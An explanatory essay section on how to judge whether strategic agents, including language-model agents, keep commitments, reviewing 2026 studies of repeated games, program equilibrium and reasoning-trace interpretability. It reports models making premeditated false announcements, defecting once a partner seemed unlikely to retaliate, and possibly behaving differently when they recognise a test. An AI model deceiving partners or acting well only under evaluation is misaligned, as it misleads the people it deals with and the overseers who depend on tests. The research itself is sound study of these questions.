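A method that picks the best candidate strategy will pick one even if all of them are bad. The share of games that no candidate can reproduce gives some indication of whether the candidates are bad, but a long list of candidates will reproduce almost any short game. In the trust game, the 32 receiver machines fitted 97.5% of the five-round games in the first sample, and a larger set of 1,058 fitted 99.6%. Such high shares are not surprising, because a receiver has at most 32 possible sequences of actions in five rounds.

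The mistakes that a model attributes to the subjects are more informative. In the example without tit-for-tat, the analyst might conclude that 60 unconditional cooperators had each made one mistake. If these mistakes were random, about ten would fall in each of the six rounds. Instead, all 60 fall in round four, just after the partner's defection. The list is missing a strategy, and the timing suggests one that punishes once.

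The computer scientists Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy developed a test of this kind that an agent can use during play. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2015), the agent starts with a hypothesis about how another agent behaves and calculates a statistic comparing the other's actions with the hypothesis's predictions. As they interact, it learns how much this statistic would vary by chance if the hypothesis were true, and it rejects the hypothesis if the discrepancy is too large to attribute to chance.

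The statistic can combine several measures, which is useful because a wrong model may do well on any one of them. Suppose the partner thinks the agent cooperates with probability 90% in every round, but the agent actually defects in every tenth round. After 100 rounds it has defected ten times, as the model predicts, but the gaps between defections reveal the error. Under the model, the next defection would come exactly ten rounds after the last only about 4% of the time, so nine such gaps in a row would be practically impossible.

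A test like this can't distinguish between models that predict the same actions. A rejection is also ambiguous, because the agent may have followed a different strategy all along or changed strategies during the game. If it changed strategies, a partner who relies on the early rounds could wrongly predict what it will do next.

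## What do studies of AI agents show about their commitments?

In the July 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, language models made private plans and public announcements before they acted. Each group of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In the simplest groups, all five agents ran on the same model, either GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. The agents announced their intended actions one after another, and after each round they saw everyone's actions and payoffs. Each agent also wrote an assessment of the others, which it saw again when it made its next plan.

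Shi and colleagues count a commitment as broken when an agent's action differs from its announcement. The agents were required to make these announcements, which were free and non-binding. The announcements are therefore more like the promises that game-show players made at the presenter's request than commitments that an agent volunteers.

### What a rate of broken commitments can hide

In the diners game, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish is worth $5 to the eater and costs $2, while an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. Each agent gains $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. But an agent that switches to the expensive dish gets a meal worth $5 more and pays only $1.20 more, so it gains by switching whatever the others order.

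In the public goods game, each agent has five tokens, and every token it contributes to a shared pot returns 0.3 to each of the five agents. In the volunteer game, an agent that volunteers gets nothing and the others get $1 each, but everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers. The table shows how often agents broke their commitments, with each figure covering 100 choices (20 groups of five):

| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
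|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, diners | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama, volunteer | 98% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| GPT, volunteer | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

A single round can mislead an observer about an agent's disposition. In the diners game, Claude broke every commitment in the first round and very few in the second, and its rate of breaking commitments averaged about 19% over the last nine rounds. Two rounds can also suggest a trend that doesn't last. In the volunteer game, Llama's rate fell by more than half after the first round and then climbed back to 70%.

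In the diners game, the average payoff is $2 plus $1 times the share of agents that order the cheap dish. Claude agents averaged $2.01 in the second round and $2.00 in every other, so they ordered the expensive dish almost every time. They all announced the cheap dish in the first round, but from the second round on they mostly announced the expensive one, so their announcements became more accurate while their orders barely changed.

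GPT did much the same in the public goods game, where the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. By the last round, its average payoff was 5.03, so GPT agents were contributing about 0.06 tokens each and usually saying so. Claude's rate of broken commitments fell similarly, but its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its contributions grew from nothing to about two tokens. A partner would do much better with Claude, although the two agents have similar records of broken commitments.

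Breaking a commitment can benefit the other players. In the diners game, Llama agents broke 98% of their commitments by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned $2.99 each on average. GPT agents broke 97% by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned $2.00.

A perfect record can also be uninformative. In another game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. Claude agents kept all 1,000 of their commitments in this game and always chose the highest effort. An agent whose partners all choose 5 earns 5 by doing the same and only 4 by choosing 4, so these agents had nothing to gain by breaking their commitments.

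Each model's rate of broken commitments varied widely between games. Averaged over the ten rounds, Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, Llama's from 10% to 99%, and GPT's from 15% to 97%. (The paper reports a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but this combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.)

### A change of disposition or of circumstances

Shi and colleagues call a broken commitment premeditated if the announcement already differed from the agent's private plan. In the conditions with the most broken commitments, more than 90% of them were premeditated. GPT in the volunteer game was an exception, with only 4.5% premeditated. When it broke a commitment in that game, it had usually announced its actual plan and then done something else.

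The prompts may have influenced these results. They instructed agents to maximise their own payouts, so an agent that followed its instructions would have ordered the expensive dish. Before each final choice, the prompts also reminded the agent of its private plan, which may have encouraged it to follow that plan. They described the choice as private, although the other agents would see it once the round ended. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the plan is text the model generated and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

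The prompts also make the change after the first round hard to interpret. The first-round prompt didn't mention that the game would repeat. The second-round prompt included the agent's assessments of the other players from "previous interactions". By then, Claude agents had learned both that they would meet the same partners again and that everyone had made false announcements. Either discovery could explain why they became more honest.

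If a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same during the game, only its prompt changes between rounds. In that sense its disposition can't have changed, because a disposition covers what the agent would do after different histories. Claude may have had the same disposition throughout, such as a tendency to make false announcements to strangers but not to partners that have caught it lying. To find out why its behavior changed, an experimenter could tell some groups at the start that the game would repeat, or show agents an invented first round in which everyone had been honest.

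### Different partners

In mixed groups, one model can exploit another. In the diners game, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, and the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, while the others ordered the expensive one. Hearing more announcements before making its own didn't help Llama, which earned $0.82 among four GPT agents when it announced first and $0.23 when it announced last.

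Such comparisons don't show how much of an agent's conduct comes from its own model and how much from its partners. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) avoids this problem in some experiments by having models play against fixed strategies, so every model faces the same kind of partner.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and varied the conditions under which they played. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

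| Conditions | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner each round, with its past interactions visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with its past partners' interactions also visible | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| A contract with enforceable payments | 0.80 |

In single games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. An observer who had watched them only with regular partners would have expected more cooperation. When partners changed every round, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. A simple rule of rewarding cooperation doesn't easily explain this.

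An agent may also change how it treats the same partner after several rounds. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, apparently because it had concluded that the partner would not retaliate. The model's first seven moves would have given the partner no sign that it was about to defect.

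### Game length and wording

If a model cooperates because it expects future rounds, it should cooperate less when the game is more likely to end. *Playing Against the Machine* describes earlier work in which language models cooperated at high rates, mostly through unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat. The chance of another round hardly affected the models' behavior, though it strongly affects people's.

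Tewolde and colleagues also found no clear response when they varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90% in repeated play with the same partner. But in their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each and mutual defectors get 1 each. With these payoffs, cooperating against grim trigger is at least as good as defecting whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more. A purely calculating agent could therefore have cooperated at every value they tried. Values below 50% would be a better test.

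What a model knows about the length of the game can also change how we should interpret its cooperation. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation rates of 89–95% over up to 15 rounds. Its first version compared these rates with the theoretical prediction that players who know the game's length will defect throughout, but nobody had told the models how the length would be set. The second version corrects the comparison and notes that conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players are optimistic enough about future rounds. With this correction, the same actions no longer appear to depart from the theory.

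A model's choices may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) says that instructions heavily influence how a model plays. It gives the example of a prompt that calls defecting "a great strategy", which would probably bias the results.

Less obvious details, such as the prompt's format, might matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test that keeps the payoffs and the number of rounds fixed but varies how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the instructions and the record of earlier rounds. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same kind of test with four models, running each condition 30 times. If a change of format alone altered how often a model cooperated, the original rate would describe the model only under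 the original prompt. A committing agent should keep its commitment however the prompt lays out the record of earlier rounds.

### Recognising a test

An agent might keep its commitments in an experiment because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activity of six models. For every model, a simple classifier could partly distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this result doesn't show that the difference affects what the models do.

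There is some evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested can change how it behaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was being evaluated. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In the paper's own tests, models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. The paper treats this rate as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

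There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on repeated games. A prompt that lists the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma looks much more like a test than ordinary work, so the problem could be serious. In a made-up example, an agent keeps 95% of its commitments when it thinks it is in a test and 50% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of experiments and in 10% of real dealings, it will keep 86% of its commitments in experiments but about 55% in real dealings. More experiments of the same kind would estimate the 86% more precisely but would not reveal that the rate is lower in real dealings.

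### Plans that agents accept or reject

Most of these experiments don't show how an agent responds to requests. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* introduces Markov commitment games, which come closer to showing this. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent accepts or rejects the joint plan. If all accept, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

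Suppose two agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma used so far and would both defect without an agreement. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would respond to the four possible plans as follows:

| Agent's proposal | Partner's proposal | Agent's payoff if both accept | Agent's payoff otherwise | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 | 1 | Accepts |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 1 | Accepts |
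| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 | Rejects |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | Either |

A partner that thinks the same way would reject the plan in the second row, so neither agent can do better than to propose cooperation and accept when the other proposes it too. The paper proves that this is an equilibrium and that both players do better in it than in any other.

The agents learn how to make proposals, when to accept plans, and what to do without an agreement. Training adjusts all three to raise an agent's own long-run payoff. It also accounts for how changing the agent's proposal would affect the other agents' willingness to accept. A trained agent may therefore accept mutual cooperation only because it has learned that doing so raises its own payoff.

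The plan in the third row would be a better test of a satisfying agent, because the agent loses 1 point by accepting it. A self-interested agent has little reason to get into this position, but an experimenter could replace its proposal with "cooperate" and see whether the agent accepts the plan. Accepting might mean that the agent goes along with its partner's wishes, or only that its training was incomplete.

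The partner's request is still indirect, since the partner proposes only its own action. The paper mentions an earlier protocol by Hughes and colleagues in which each agent proposes a plan for everyone, so a proposal also states what the partner wants the agent to do. The plan binds the agents only if their proposals match. Neither protocol would show whether an agent resists the temptation to break an agreement, because agreements are binding in both.

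The contracts in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. Agents proposed contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to accept the winning contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as profitable as defection whatever the other player did. An agent that accepted such a contract and then cooperated could have been purely self-interested.

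### Reading the other player's program

A partner sees one run of the game, but a developer can often restart an AI agent, change one line of its history and run it many times to see how it responds to histories that never occurred. A developer who can also read the agent's program might not need to run it at all.

Game theorists have studied what happens when players can read each other's programs. Tewolde and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, which introduced program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's text and then chooses an action. In equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

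Suppose both players in a single prisoner's dilemma submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate, like the flexible lawyers in the divorce example, and each player earns 5. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because it defects against a copy that contains one extra space. A more flexible program could run the other program and copy its action, but two such programs would run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program should, with a small probability, cooperate without running the other program, which eventually ends the chain. If the probability is 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Two of these programs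 always cooperate, even if their text differs.

A program's text can show how the agent would respond to a defection even if its partner never defects, but not why the agent's owner chose that program. The owner may have chosen it only because it was the most profitable one to show to others, and may replace it when it no longer is.

Access to a program can also be conditional. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied commitment games in which players can make the disclosure of their private information depend on the other player's commitments. For example, an agent might reveal the lowest price it would accept only to a partner whose program will split the gains equally. Without this condition, a partner that learned the price could offer exactly that and keep all the gains.

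A satisfying agent has a similar reason for caution, since a partner that knows it grants requests can ask for more. It might show its program only to partners that have bound themselves not to take advantage of it, so an observer that can't do this shouldn't treat the agent's refusal to show its program as proof of bad intentions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also notes that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, which is one reason its agents reveal only their proposed actions for the current round.

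### What reading a program cannot settle

No general procedure can decide what every program will do. If a checker could always determine whether a program would ever defect against a partner that always cooperates, we could use it to determine whether any given computation ever finishes. We would write an agent that runs one step of the computation in each round, cooperates until the computation finishes, and then defects. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every computation, so the checker can't exist.

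This limit matters less in short games. If an agent doesn't randomise, responds only to its partner's actions and always answers within a fixed time, we can try all 1,023 sequences of partner actions it could face in ten rounds. This soon becomes impractical as the game gets longer.

Neural networks pose a different problem. A language model does a fixed amount of computation to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), but its behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. A developer can read every weight without finding a rule such as "punish a defection".

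Researchers can partly interpret a network's internal activity. Chaipat and colleagues used a method that estimates which words the activity at each layer makes the model more likely to produce later. In one round against tit-for-tat, the method detected the concept of exploitation 605 tokens before the model first wrote the word "exploit". It also found signs of concerns about exploitation or punishment that didn't appear in the model's written reasoning. But detecting the concept of exploitation doesn't by itself show whether the model fears that its partner will exploit it or is considering exploiting its partner. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a partner usually doesn't have.

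Written reasoning is easier to read, but it may not have produced the action. Chaipat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models settled on their answers early, so most of the remaining text had little effect. They tested this in 250 games against five fixed strategies by stopping the model after each sentence and measuring how likely it was to defect. They also removed individual sentences to see how the later predictions changed.

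The reasoning seemed to matter in these games. The model usually settled on a view of its partner before it chose an action. Its choice typically became final only about 98% of the way through the reasoning, so someone who read only the first half of the reasoning could have predicted the wrong action.

In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ultimately misidentified its partner's strategy, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects. The two strategies look identical during mutual defection, so the model's continued defection kept it from discovering the error.

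The model could also choose well without correctly identifying its partner's strategy. Against a partner that chose at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87%. It already tended to defect when it was uncertain, so it happened to favor the right action. An observer who saw only its actions might have thought it understood its partner.
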